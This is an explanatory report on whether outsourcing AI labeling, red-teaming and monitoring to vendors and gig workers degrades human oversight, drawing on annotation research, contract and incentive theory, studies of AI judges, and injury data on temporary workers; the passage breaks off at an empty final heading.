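# Outsourced labor and the quality of human oversight in AI development

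## The human work in AI development and the terms on which it is hired

Companies that build AI systems need people to judge what a good answer looks like, look for harmful behavior before release, and review what the systems do once the public is using them. In this report, human oversight means any human judgment that shapes, tests or watches an AI system. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta outsource much of this work to outside suppliers, including vendors (companies that supply labeling, testing or review), staffing agencies, freelancers and online task platforms. Whether outsourcing makes oversight worse matters because developers train their models on these judgments and rely partly on them to decide whether a model is safe to release.

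### Labeling, red-teaming and monitoring

Labeling, also called annotation, means attaching a judgment to a piece of data. On one project for Meta, about 5,000 freelancers collected videos from Instagram Reels and tagged whatever appeared in them. Josh Dzieza reported on the project in *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers.

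Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, to find failures before others do. The vendor Mercor advertised a red-teaming job on the job board AITraining.jobs under the title *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*. The job pays $48 to $52 an hour for writing and classifying German prompts that test how models handle sensitive topics.

Monitoring means reviewing what a system or its users do, often in cases that software has flagged. One of Dzieza's interviewees, called Katya in the article, did similar work. She read conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam, and scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Her work was closer to quality review than to a search for misuse, but the activity is much the same.

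An important labeling task for chatbots is the preference comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Since the reward model also scores answers that no person has read, a bad habit among raters can affect far more answers than the ones they compared.

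### Employment arrangements

An employment arrangement is the set of legal and practical terms on which a person works. Five of them recur in AI development.

| Arrangement | Who employs the worker | Who directs the work | Usual form of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The developer | The developer | Salary or wage |
| Agency worker | A staffing agency | The developer, as host firm | Wage from the agency |
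| Annotation company staff | A vendor, often at a shared site | The vendor's managers, to the client's requirements | Wage from the vendor |
| Individually hired freelancer or expert | Nobody; the person is an independent contractor | Project managers at a vendor or developer | By the hour or by the task |
| Crowdworker | Nobody | Nobody closely; the platform displays written instructions | By the task |

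Research on annotation mostly uses coarser categories. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and recorded who annotated the data. It defines an expert as someone who annotates because of domain knowledge or prior experience with the task. A contractor is someone the project hires individually, such as a student helper or a freelancer from a site like Upwork. Managers usually know contractors by name and can deal with them directly. Crowdworkers come through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, do very short tasks and stay relatively anonymous, with tens or hundreds of people each annotating a small part of the data.

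These definitions overlap because "expert" describes what a person knows, while "contractor" and "crowd" describe how a project found and hired them. A tax lawyer whom Mercor pays by the hour, for example, is both an expert and a contractor. Agency workers and annotation company staff have no separate category, and a finding about "contractors" may not apply to either group.

The arrangements also bring different protections. In *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an interview study mostly of firms that label data for self-driving cars, annotation company staff had pensions and insurance that platform workers lack, but also tight supervision, unpaid overtime and little prospect of promotion. Mercor's freelancers have looser terms. One listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers 10 to 20 hours a week as an independent contractor working with an unnamed AI lab, after a three-minute conversation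 with an AI interviewer and a short paid assessment, on a project that may end early. Independent contractors are not entitled to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Three class-action suits against Mercor, which Dzieza describes, argue that the company controls its workers too closely for them to count as independent. Crowdworkers have the weakest position over pay. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), the buyer decides whether work is good enough before deciding whether to pay for it, and some platforms let the buyer keep work it has rejected.

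### From the developer to the worker and back

*Safe RLHF* (2023), a study that collected separate preference judgments on how helpful and how harmless a model's answers were, shows the usual division of labor. The researchers wrote the instructions, producing two annotation guides because they had noticed in early consultations that annotators could find it hard to keep the two qualities apart. A local annotation firm recruited and trained the annotators, handed out the batches and collected them. The firm's quality control team checked each finished batch before the researchers evaluated it again. In this kind of arrangement, the developer pays the vendor, which pays the workers.

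The researchers call these annotators "crowdworkers", although a firm recruited, trained and managed them. They were more like annotation company staff than like the anonymous platform workers Klie and colleagues had in mind. Such mismatches are common enough that a study's label for its workers is a poor guide to how they were hired and managed.

Other chains are longer. At the two annotation companies in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), the client's requirements governed all the work. Reviewers and quality assurance (QA) analysts checked and corrected annotations before delivery, adding at least two layers of control. Large clients sometimes gave the same dataset to several annotation companies or hired outside consultants to evaluate them. Some annotation companies subcontracted parts of large projects to other firms. Runyon (2025) notes in *Human Layer of AI* that each intermediary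 takes a fee, which reduces what the worker receives.

Work for the largest AI developers also tends to come in bursts. People across the industry described the pattern to Dzieza. A developer finds, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. They work until they have produced enough data for a batch, then the job stops while the developer trains on it and looks at the result. The developer may then want something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or presses people to work faster. The chemists often do not know who the client is, so they cannot easily ask the developer to clarify its instructions.

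### The market in 2025 and 2026

The vendors that supply this labor have grown large. The Information reported in June 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay close to $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the biggest labeling companies. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI, $10 billion for Mercor and $2.2 billion for Turing. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion a year in gross revenue from AI training, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

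The number of workers is harder to establish because the companies count different things. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, which seems to count everyone registered rather than those actively working. People also sign up with several vendors at once. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an account that Longreads excerpted, describes getting and losing work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, so adding up the platforms' totals would count her four times.

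Advertised pay ranges from about minimum wage to the fees of a senior lawyer. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reported a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150 on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. The site earns commission on some referrals. The vendor micro1 offered $12 to $15 an hour for an *AI Video Evaluator*. Surge AI has offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of startup chief executives and venture capitalists, according to a Bloomberg report that Slashdot summarized in *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Rates also vary widely between vendors for the same broad kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found Surge AI advertising $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24.

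Hourly rates are a poor guide to income, however. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages roughly $133 per contractor per day, or less than three hours' pay at the median advertised rate.

The work has changed along with the pay. Scale AI grew large with a worldwide workforce of several hundred thousand people who labeled material for autonomous vehicles, shopping sites and chatbots. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) reports that in early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Dzieza's later feature attributes the shift to the results of training on general raters' grades, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but remained unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. For other fields, developers began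 paying professionals to write the tests. A worker now typically writes a difficult prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what a good answer must contain. Other workers grade the rubric or use it to grade a model. A Mercor listing on jobRxiv, *Mathematics Domain Expert*, asks for senior mathematicians to write the reference solutions and proofs that define what "correct" looks like.

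Each person's work therefore matters more, because a mistake in a rubric affects the grading of every answer scored against it, while a careless preference comparison spoils only one data point.

### Four measures of oversight quality

Klie and colleagues suggest that dataset projects aim for accuracy, stability over time, reproducibility between annotators, and freedom from systematic error. These aims suit labeling well, but red-teaming and monitoring need more. All three kinds of work can be judged by accuracy, consistency, coverage of what matters, and problems reported.

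Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right, given the instructions and the purpose behind them. Errors can be random, differing from rater to rater, or shared, leaning the same way. If three raters each err independently on 10% of items with two possible labels, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three make the same mistake because they follow the same misleading instruction, a majority vote doesn't correct it. Estimating accuracy takes more checking than most projects do. Klie and colleagues recount that the makers of TACRED, a widely used language dataset, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but researchers who later checked the whole dataset found a rate of 23.9%.

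Consistency is whether different people, or the same person on different days, judge similar cases the same way. Raw agreement can overstate consistency when one answer is far more common than the other. Suppose two monitors each flag 5% of conversations as unsafe and agree on 92% of all conversations. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second monitor flagged only one in five of the conversations that the first one flagged. Even high agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since people can make the same mistake.

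Coverage is the share of important problems that the work finds. A red team has high accuracy but poor coverage if it correctly documents forty trivial failures and misses the one that helps a user build a weapon. Coverage is difficult to measure because nobody knows the full list of failures unless an experimenter has planted them.

"Problems reported" refers to whether people who notice something wrong, such as a faulty instruction, a dangerous answer or colleagues passing off AI output as their own, tell someone who can act on it. A simple count of reports can mislead, because a low count may mean that there are few problems or that workers fear losing their jobs if they speak up.

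### Separating the arrangement from its conditions

Suppose a developer finds that its own employees make fewer labeling errors than a vendor's workers. The employees probably also earn more, have had more training, have been in the job longer, know the subject better and sit near the person who wrote the instructions. Any of these could explain the lower error rate.

Workers hired on different terms may also have had different tasks. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide that grew out of a workshop with more than 30 annotation managers at Bloomberg, recommends crowdworkers for simple tasks on public data, vendors for more complex or private work, and full-time employees for complex work that needs expertise. It would let only employees handle personally identifiable information. A firm that follows this advice cannot learn much from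 comparing the error rates of its three workforces, because their tasks differ.

Working conditions can change while the outsourcing arrangement stays the same. In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram tagging project, which had paid $21 an hour, and invited the same workers to an identical job at $16. Pay fell by 24% and the team leads and help channels disappeared, but the vendor, the task and the contract type did not change. If errors had risen afterwards, outsourcing itself could not have been the cause. The vendor's contract with its client also matters. Tseng and colleagues warn that paying a vendor per item may encourage speed, while a flat rate with quality targets may encourage care.

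Training is especially easy to overlook. Klie and colleagues found that only 18% of the papers they examined with human annotators mention training, almost always for contractors or crowdworkers, and just one reports training experts. Yet a meta-study they cite, by Bayerl and Paul, found that agreement between annotators rises with the intensity of training, and that experts benefit too. Tenure, the time a person has spent in the same job, has a partly similar effect, because annotators are unsure at first and their early labels may not match their later ones. A workforce that starts afresh with every project spends more of its time in that early phase. Location also affects working hours, so a vendor's staff in a distant time zone may wait until the next day for an answer about an ambiguous case.

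The best way to isolate the effect of the hiring arrangement itself would be to give employees and outside workers the same task, instructions, pay and training, and compare the results. But a developer choosing between hiring and outsourcing also needs to know how outsourcing changes pay and tenure. If outsourcing makes it easy to cut pay or to drop people between batches, the errors that follow are also a consequence of outsourcing. A developer that has already settled on a vendor has more use for the separate effects of pay, tenure and training, since it can write better pay, longer projects and proper training into the contract.

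## The main views on whether outsourcing weakens oversight

Most people in this debate agree that badly paid and badly trained raters make mistakes, but they disagree about how much outsourcing is to blame. Labor researchers and unions think outsourcing itself produces the bad conditions. Many annotation managers think the conditions depend on how well the employer manages the work, whether or not it is outsourced. Vendors argue that outside raters often have knowledge that a developer's own staff lack. Some AI researchers expect the question to matter less as models take over the grading.

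### Insecure work and divided responsibility

The fullest academic case against outsourced data work is *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), by Milagros Miceli, who leads research at the DAIR Institute, and Julian Posada, a sociologist now at Yale. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's word for the mix of rules, habits and tools through which power works. Miceli and Posada studied three platforms in Venezuela and an annotation company in Argentina, reading 210 instruction documents and interviewing 55 workers, managers and clients.

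Critics of outsourcing argue that good labeling sometimes requires workers to question an instruction. Doing so is dangerous for people who depend on the income and whom a platform can drop without explanation. Because intermediaries stand between workers and the client, a worker who does object may not reach anyone with the authority to change anything. The critics conclude that outsourced workers will often follow instructions they think are wrong, and that the client's mistakes will end up in the data.

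Juan, a Venezuelan worker, lost his account and his unpaid earnings without learning why. He could have asked in the platform's chat channel, but he believed that questions there got people banned. One client's instructions for labeling road scenes had no label for people sleeping or lying in the street. The platforms scored workers partly by comparing their answers with the majority's, and workers wrote guides to help one another match it. Raters who aim for the expected answer no longer make independent errors, so a majority vote protects less well against mistakes.

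Unions in the United States put more stress on time and training. Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) argues that workers' lack of control over their work leads to "higher-risk AI systems". It draws on a survey of 160 data workers and reports that 87% regularly get tasks they lack the training for. That figure favors the union's case because, according to the full report from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), it includes everyone who did not answer "never". About 46% said it happened at least weekly, which is still a lot. But the survey covered contract data workers, so it cannot show whether a developer's own employees would have complained less.

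Critics say divided responsibility makes the problem worse because workers may not know whom they are working for. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation in which Kenyan labelers on the platform Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it. Dachwitz (2026) notes in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, a report on the launch of Data Workers United, that confidentiality clauses often stop workers from discussing their work at all. Data Workers United is an international network of workers and researchers that held its first meeting in late November 2026. Paul Barrett made a related argument in calling on social media companies to stop outsourcing content moderation, and Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues have raised similar labor concerns about red-teaming.

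*Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Posada now sees the same terms spreading to doctors and lawyers. The argument about fear is probably weaker for them. One of the Venezuelan workers had diabetes and paid for her insulin with her platform income, which was her only income. A lawyer with a practice risks much less by telling a vendor that its rubric is wrong.

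### Good management under any employer

Annotation managers tend to explain errors differently. Eva, a manager at an annotation company in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada that errors come less from laziness than from workers misunderstanding the requirements or interpreting the same image in different ways. Some workers agree. In the CWA report, a fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of bad or unusable work. This is only one person's guess, but the fact-checker had no reason to defend the vendors.

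This view assumes that a rater's accuracy depends on understanding the task, having time for it and staying long enough to become good at it. It also assumes that a client can secure all of these through a vendor, and that a developer can neglect them with its own staff. If so, once we know the instructions, pay, tenure and management, also knowing who employs the raters should help little in judging quality.

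Google used to encourage its raters, who worked for outside firms, to pass specialized answers to someone with the right expertise. In late 2024, according to CWA, it began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood. Google made this rule itself, and the rule would presumably have produced bad ratings from its own employees too.

Even the critics' own interviews give this view some support. The clients Miceli and Posada interviewed had used both platforms and annotation companies, and all of them found the companies better, though more expensive. The companies were better because the same team stayed through a project and could talk to a manager who passed on feedback. Both options are outsourcing, so outsourcing itself can't explain the difference in quality. However, several of these clients preferred to keep work in-house when it required long familiarity with the data.

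People who take this view usually want better vendors. *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) points to Karya, an Indian organization that pays rural workers 20 times the minimum wage and offers them training and royalties. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* shares the unions' premise that working conditions affect the safety of the resulting systems. It offers guidance to help developers hold vendors to account and a template for public reporting. Whether such remedies can work depends on how much of good oversight a contract can specify.

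### Contracts that cannot specify quality

Economists have a precise version of the worry that vendors cut corners. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. They argue that employees and contractors could deliver the same result if a contract could describe the service completely. Real contracts leave some things unspecified, and whoever controls the operation decides how to handle them.

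A labeling contract can specify the number of items, the deadline, and the error rate allowed on a checked sample, but it can hardly specify how much thought a rater should give to an ambiguous answer that nobody will check. The vendor can therefore shorten the training or hire cheaper raters without breaking the contract.

In the model, a manager puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but does b(e) worth of damage to quality. Quality effort adds β(i), after its own costs. Each unit of effort costs 1, so the best choice for everyone together satisfies:

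c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

The prime marks mean the gain or damage from one more unit of effort. A contractor who controls the operation chooses differently:

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The damage b has dropped out, because the buyer bears it, so the contractor cuts costs too far. The contractor also does too little to improve quality, since it must bargain with the buyer over any extra payment and keeps only half the gain. For an employee, who needs the employer's approval for both kinds of change, the conditions are:

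½λ(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and ½λβ′(i) = 1

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the employer needs this particular employee to carry out the idea. Employees take the damage into account but have weak reasons to change anything, especially if they are easy to replace.

An invented example shows how the better choice can depend on the damage done by cost-cutting. Suppose that effort e spent on cost-cutting saves 20√e and does damage of 0.6e, and that the employee is irreplaceable (λ = 1). The contractor puts in 100 units of effort and the employee about 15. After subtracting damage and effort, the contractor's cost-cutting is worth 40 and the employee's 53. If the damage is only 0.2e, the contractor's is worth 80 and the employee's 66. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out always costs less but may give better or worse quality.

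For AI oversight, the theory supports the critics of outsourcing where judgments are hard to check and cheaper labor makes them significantly worse. It supports the view that good management is enough where a developer can specify and test what it wants. It also partly supports the vendors' view, because a contractor has a stronger incentive to find better methods than an employee whom the developer could easily replace.

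AI development differs from prisons in two relevant ways, though. First, the model assumes that buyer and supplier are stuck with each other, while AI developers can switch vendors or give several of them the same data. Hart and colleagues think competition strengthens the case for contracting when buyers can judge quality for themselves, but a developer may not notice subtly bad preference data until it has trained a model on them, if it notices at all. Second, the model is about who controls the operation, and a firm that hires agency workers directs their work itself. The model therefore gives less reason to worry about agency workers than about a vendor that runs its own site.

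### Paying for the part that is easy to count

The raters' own pay can create a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which some parts are easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not cover.

Applied to labeling, the simplest version of the model has a rater who divides attention between volume, t₁, and care over hard items, t₂. The effort costs the rater C(t₁ + t₂), so a minute spent on one is a minute lost to the other. If the platform pays α₁ per unit of volume and α₂ per unit of care, the rater chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize:

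α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

When the platform cannot measure care, α₂ is zero. The rater then earns more by spending every minute on volume, so a rater motivated only by money spends no time on care. A higher piece rate makes the rater work more but doesn't fix this. A fixed wage removes the financial reason to favor volume, and the rater can divide a normal day's effort as the employer asks. The argument assumes, as most employers do, that people will do a reasonable amount of work on a fixed wage.

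Platforms could try to measure how careful raters are by checking a few of their items. But the measure is noisy, and a careful rater who is given difficult items may lose pay or be removed from the project. In the model, a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay of ½rα²σ² to accept this risk, where r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, α is how much pay depends on the measure, and σ² is the variance of the measure's errors.

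Two accounts in the CWA report fit the theory closely. A rater at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that might run for three hours, with no pay for time beyond the five minutes. A worker on the platform Outlier said they had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. A tester on those terms does best by finding any failure quickly, even if the developer would rather know about more serious ones.

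Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about how people are paid. A vendor can pay salaries and a developer can set quotas for its own staff, so the theory partly supports the view that employment status matters little. But they also use it to explain why firms employ people directly when their work is hard to measure. For instance, a magazine may pay freelance writers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage. If piece rates and outsourcing usually occur together, critics have reason to treat them as one problem.

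The paper also suggests putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, and using strong incentives only in the first. An annotation project could pay by the item for simple labels and give the disputed cases to salaried reviewers, whoever employs them.

### Expertise, languages and a second pair of eyes

Vendors argue that outsourcing gives developers quick access to a wide range of experts. Matt Fitzpatrick, head of the vendor Invisible, told Fast Company Middle East that a client may want 50 experts in computational biology overnight and usable data within a week. It would be impractical for a developer to employ such people all year when it needs them for only a few weeks. The same article mentions reports that OpenAI has directly hired more than 100 former bankers, so developers can build their own expert teams when they need one field for long enough.

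Outsourced workers can also know the languages and customs of a model's users. Okolo and Tano point to harmful posts that use local slang and to sarcasm, which differs between cultures. A reviewer who doesn't know the slang will approve the harmful post, even if the job is secure and well paid.

Outsiders may also be more independent. Employees who helped build a model may be reluctant to find a fault that would delay its release, and may share the assumptions that caused it. If good oversight requires knowledge and independence that a developer's staff lack, and outsiders can supply both, outsourcing should improve oversight.

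The benefit of outsourcing is easiest to see when outsiders work alongside employees. If employees miss 30% of serious failures, outside testers miss 40%, and their misses are unrelated, only 12% get past both groups. A developer that replaced its employees with the outsiders would go from missing 30% to missing 40%.

But paying someone outside the company doesn't guarantee independence, because vendors and freelancers want more work from the client. Workers' local knowledge can also go unused. Okolo and Tano complain that clients make workers apply American racial categories in places where those make little sense. Only one of the three Venezuelan platforms let workers comment on the outputs they were judging, and its tasks were timed. A vendor can supply workers who know enough to spot problems in the instructions, but this helps only if the client is willing to listen to them.

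### AI graders in place of human raters

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces human raters in choosing between two answers. The rest of the training can stay much the same. Developers also use models as judges to score answers against a rubric or to evaluate finished systems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this use of models spread from preference labels to evaluation and then to rubric-based training in fields where no program can check the answer.

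One argument is that outsourcing will matter less as human judgments become a smaller part of oversight. AI graders cost far less than people and often agree with them about as well as people agree with one another, so, on this view, developers will use them for more and more of the work.

Recent evidence for the first steps is good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of this kind of training, finds that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical setting where evaluation took 96% less time than it did with human experts.

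Researchers now directly test whether a model can replace a human rater. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced human raters one at a time with various models and measured the change in agreement on 103 criteria for grading student answers. For most criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace one rater. The Alternative Annotator Test leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the others, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), two small Gemini models, each used on a different task, passed this test against three graduate students. By the test's standard, the first model did better than two of the students, and the second did better than all three.

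These tests still use people to set the standard, and they are poor at detecting rare mistakes. The graduate students labeled 50 items per task, and a judge that fails badly on one item in 200 has about a 78% chance of getting through 50 items without such a failure. That may be acceptable for summaries, but it gives little assurance about a monitor looking for rare but dangerous behavior.

AI judges also make a different kind of error from human raters. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. This difference can matter more than accuracy on single items. For example, if a model is wrong on 5% of two-way choices and repeats the same mistakes every time, taking a majority of its repeated votes leaves the error rate at 5%. Three human raters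 who are each wrong 10% of the time, but independently of one another, have an error rate of only 2.8% by majority vote. They lose this advantage if they also share the same errors.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists some known biases of LLM judges, including a preference for their own writing. It also cites a test in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that barely tracked those of a human panel. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a risk in using AI to help human raters, who become less accurate when a model suggests a wrong label first because some accept it uncritically.

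The main reply to the fading view is that somebody has to decide what counts as correct. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that human judgment defines the right label for much of what developers want to evaluate, such as the quality of a response. Human judgment is needed most where models are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends human evaluation of at least a sample whenever an AI judge evaluates text in a language with little training data.

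It is less clear how far AI judges have replaced human evaluators. In academic research, human evaluation is declining but has not disappeared. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that half of the papers on long-form text in its manual review used AI judges. At EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, the share of papers that used both people and AI judges to assess the same quality rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) also found a decline in human evaluation in 2025. Yet papers with AI judges were more likely than others to report human evaluation, which suggests that AI judges are not simply replacing people.

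Spending is the best evidence of what AI developers do, since academic habits are a weak guide. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders, which put developers' spending on training data at more than $10 billion in 2025 and rising. So AI graders have probably taken over much of the routine comparison, while developers pay more for the human work that remains. One contract worker on Google projects told CWA about rating tasks "that were literally about rating AI tasks". A mistake in such work, like a mistake in a rubric, can affect everything the AI judge later grades, so the terms on which people do it still matter.

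### The factual questions in dispute

- Do temporary and contract workers have more accidents and make more errors than permanent employees with the same experience who do the same job?
- Do employees, annotation company staff and crowdworkers label with different accuracy when they have the same task, instructions and training?
- How much do higher pay, or pay by the hour, reduce labeling errors, and how many of the remaining errors does checking remove before they reach a model?
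- Do outside red-teamers find serious failures that employees miss, and do they miss failures that employees would find?
- Do contracted monitors catch harmful behavior as reliably as employees, and does high turnover make them worse at it?
- Are contract workers who notice a problem less likely than employees to report it to someone who can act?
- Do AI graders make the same mistakes as the models they grade, so that only people would catch them?

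## Accidents, training and errors among temporary and contract workers

Official statistics record injuries at work, often with the injured person's type of contract, but not labeling errors. Accidents and labeling errors can both happen because someone new to a task misreads a situation that a more practiced colleague would have recognized. With injury records, researchers can test across millions of workers whether temporary and contract workers have more accidents, and they can use follow-up interviews to find out whether these workers get less training.

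### Injury claims in Washington State and Ohio

Washington State has unusually good records for comparing injuries among temporary and permanent workers. Its insurance fund covers about 75% of eligible workers and classifies jobs by risk, with separate classes for staffing agency employees. Employers also report hours worked. Foley (2017), in *Factors underlying observed injury rate differences between temporary workers and permanent peers*, used these records for 2011 to 2015 and found that agency workers filed claims for lost workdays at 2.01 times the rate of permanent workers (95% confidence interval 1.85 to 2.16), after adjusting for the mix of risk classes. One sentence in the paper mistakenly attributes this figure to permanent workers. SHARP's *Temporary Worker Injury Claims* (2017), a summary from the state research program where Foley worked, also puts temporary workers' claim rates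 at about twice those of permanent workers.

Before the adjustment the ratio was 1.44. The adjustment raised it because agency workers were more common in classes with few claims, so the gap does not come from agencies supplying people mainly to dangerous industries. It could still come from agency workers doing riskier tasks within a class, or from their being younger and newer to the job, since Foley could not adjust the claim rates for age, sex or tenure. The ratio ranged from 0.82 in warehousing to 5.25 in agriculture. It has since fallen to 1.66 for 2016 to 2021, according to SHARP's *Temporary Worker Injury Claims* (2023).

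Ohio has more claims than Washington but a weaker measure of how much people worked. In *Comparative analyses of workers’ compensation claims of injury among temporary and permanent employed workers in Ohio*, Al‐Tarawneh, Wurzelbacher and Bertke (2020) analyzed more than 1.3 million claims from 2001 to 2013, about 45,000 from agency workers. Ohio's system records payroll instead of hours, so the researchers counted injuries per dollar of wages. Injured permanent workers had earned about twice as much per week as injured agency workers. If agency workers earned less because they worked fewer hours, their injury rate was 2.29 times that of permanent workers. If they worked the same hours for lower hourly pay, each dollar of payroll covered about twice as much work, and the ratio drops to 1.06. The true ratio is probably somewhere between, so the gap could be anything from negligible to larger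 than Washington's.

Clerical work is the job in these records most similar to data labeling, and the results for it differ between the two states. In Ohio, agency clerks had serious injuries (those with eight or more days off work) at a rate at least 1.30 times that of permanent clerks. That estimate assumes the pay gap between the two groups comes entirely from lower hourly pay, and the ratio rises to 2.25 if the gap comes entirely from shorter hours. In Washington, office services was one of only two classes in which agency workers did not have a higher injury rate than permanent workers. Neither comparison could control for age or tenure, and in both states injured agency workers were younger and newer to their jobs than injured permanent workers.

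### Training, screening and supervision

To look for causes, Foley's team interviewed 460 people by telephone who had recently filed claims, 194 of them agency workers and 266 permanent workers. The team chose permanent workers who resembled the agency workers in type of work, sex, age and tenure. The odds ratios below adjust for these characteristics and for ethnicity, education and income. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of giving a particular answer were twice as high among agency workers.

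| Answer | Agency workers | Permanent workers | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training from the agency never, or only at the start | 88.0% | 44.7% | 2.74 (1.82–4.12) |
| Safety training from the host never, or only at the start | 75.3% | 44.7% | 1.87 (1.25–2.80) |
| Agency's training never or rarely adequate | 37.1% | 28.0% | 1.16 (0.75–1.79) |
| Host's training never or rarely adequate | 36.7% | 28.0% | 0.83 (0.53–1.30) |
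| Host checked for experience with the task | 42.7% | 65.4% | 0.46 (0.30–0.72) |
| Agency or host checked for experience | 58.3% | 65.4% | 0.84 (0.54–1.32) |
| Close supervision at the worksite | 65.0% | 55.6% | 1.49 (1.00–2.23) |

Agency workers got training less often, even after adjusting for tenure. But they were no more likely to call their training inadequate, and they reported somewhat closer supervision. Of ten types of hazard, they reported none significantly more often and four significantly less often: falls, dust, crowding and biological hazards. Hosts may be keeping agency workers away from some dangers. For example, agency managers told Foley that they forbade work at great heights. New workers with little training may also fail to notice hazards that a permanent worker would report.

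Some of the training gap may come from how the questions were asked. An agency worker can be trained by the agency or the host, but the study compares each of them separately with a permanent worker's single employer. When Foley counted workers whose experience either the agency or the host had checked, the gap in those checks shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The paper has no combined figure for training. The host's figure is probably the fairest to use, because the host knows the site.

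Interviewing only injured people does not necessarily distort the odds ratios. If regular training reduces the risk of injury by the same proportion for everyone, poorly trained people will be overrepresented to the same degree in both groups, so the ratio between the groups will not change. The interviews cannot show whether missing training caused any of the injuries, because they include no uninjured workers for comparison.

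Agency workers' short stays may explain why hosts train them less. Menger‐Ogle, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety and health*, interviewed representatives of 15 American staffing companies, and all 15 said that hosts treat temporary workers differently from their own staff. One described clients who see no point in training a person who will be there for 20-odd days. Staffing firms have an interest in blaming their clients, but the reasoning is believable, because a host gets little benefit from paying to train a worker who leaves within the month.

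Information can also get lost between the two employers. Ten of the 15 representatives complained that hosts change a worker's job without telling the agency, so a person the agency screened to run a machine may end up driving a forklift. One said that what the agency agrees with the host's main office is unlikely to reach the manager on the floor. In Foley's interviews, about half of the agency workers whose duties had changed said the agency did not know.

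A 2021 Washington law requires host employers in construction and manufacturing to document job hazards, tell the staffing agency about them, and update workers' training when a change of job or location brings new hazards, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Some temporary workers much more likely to get hurt on the job* (2021). Workers may refuse a new task if they haven't been trained for it. The law took effect in late July 2021, too late to explain much of the fall in the state's ratio between 2016 and 2021.

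### Tenure as a cause and as a consequence

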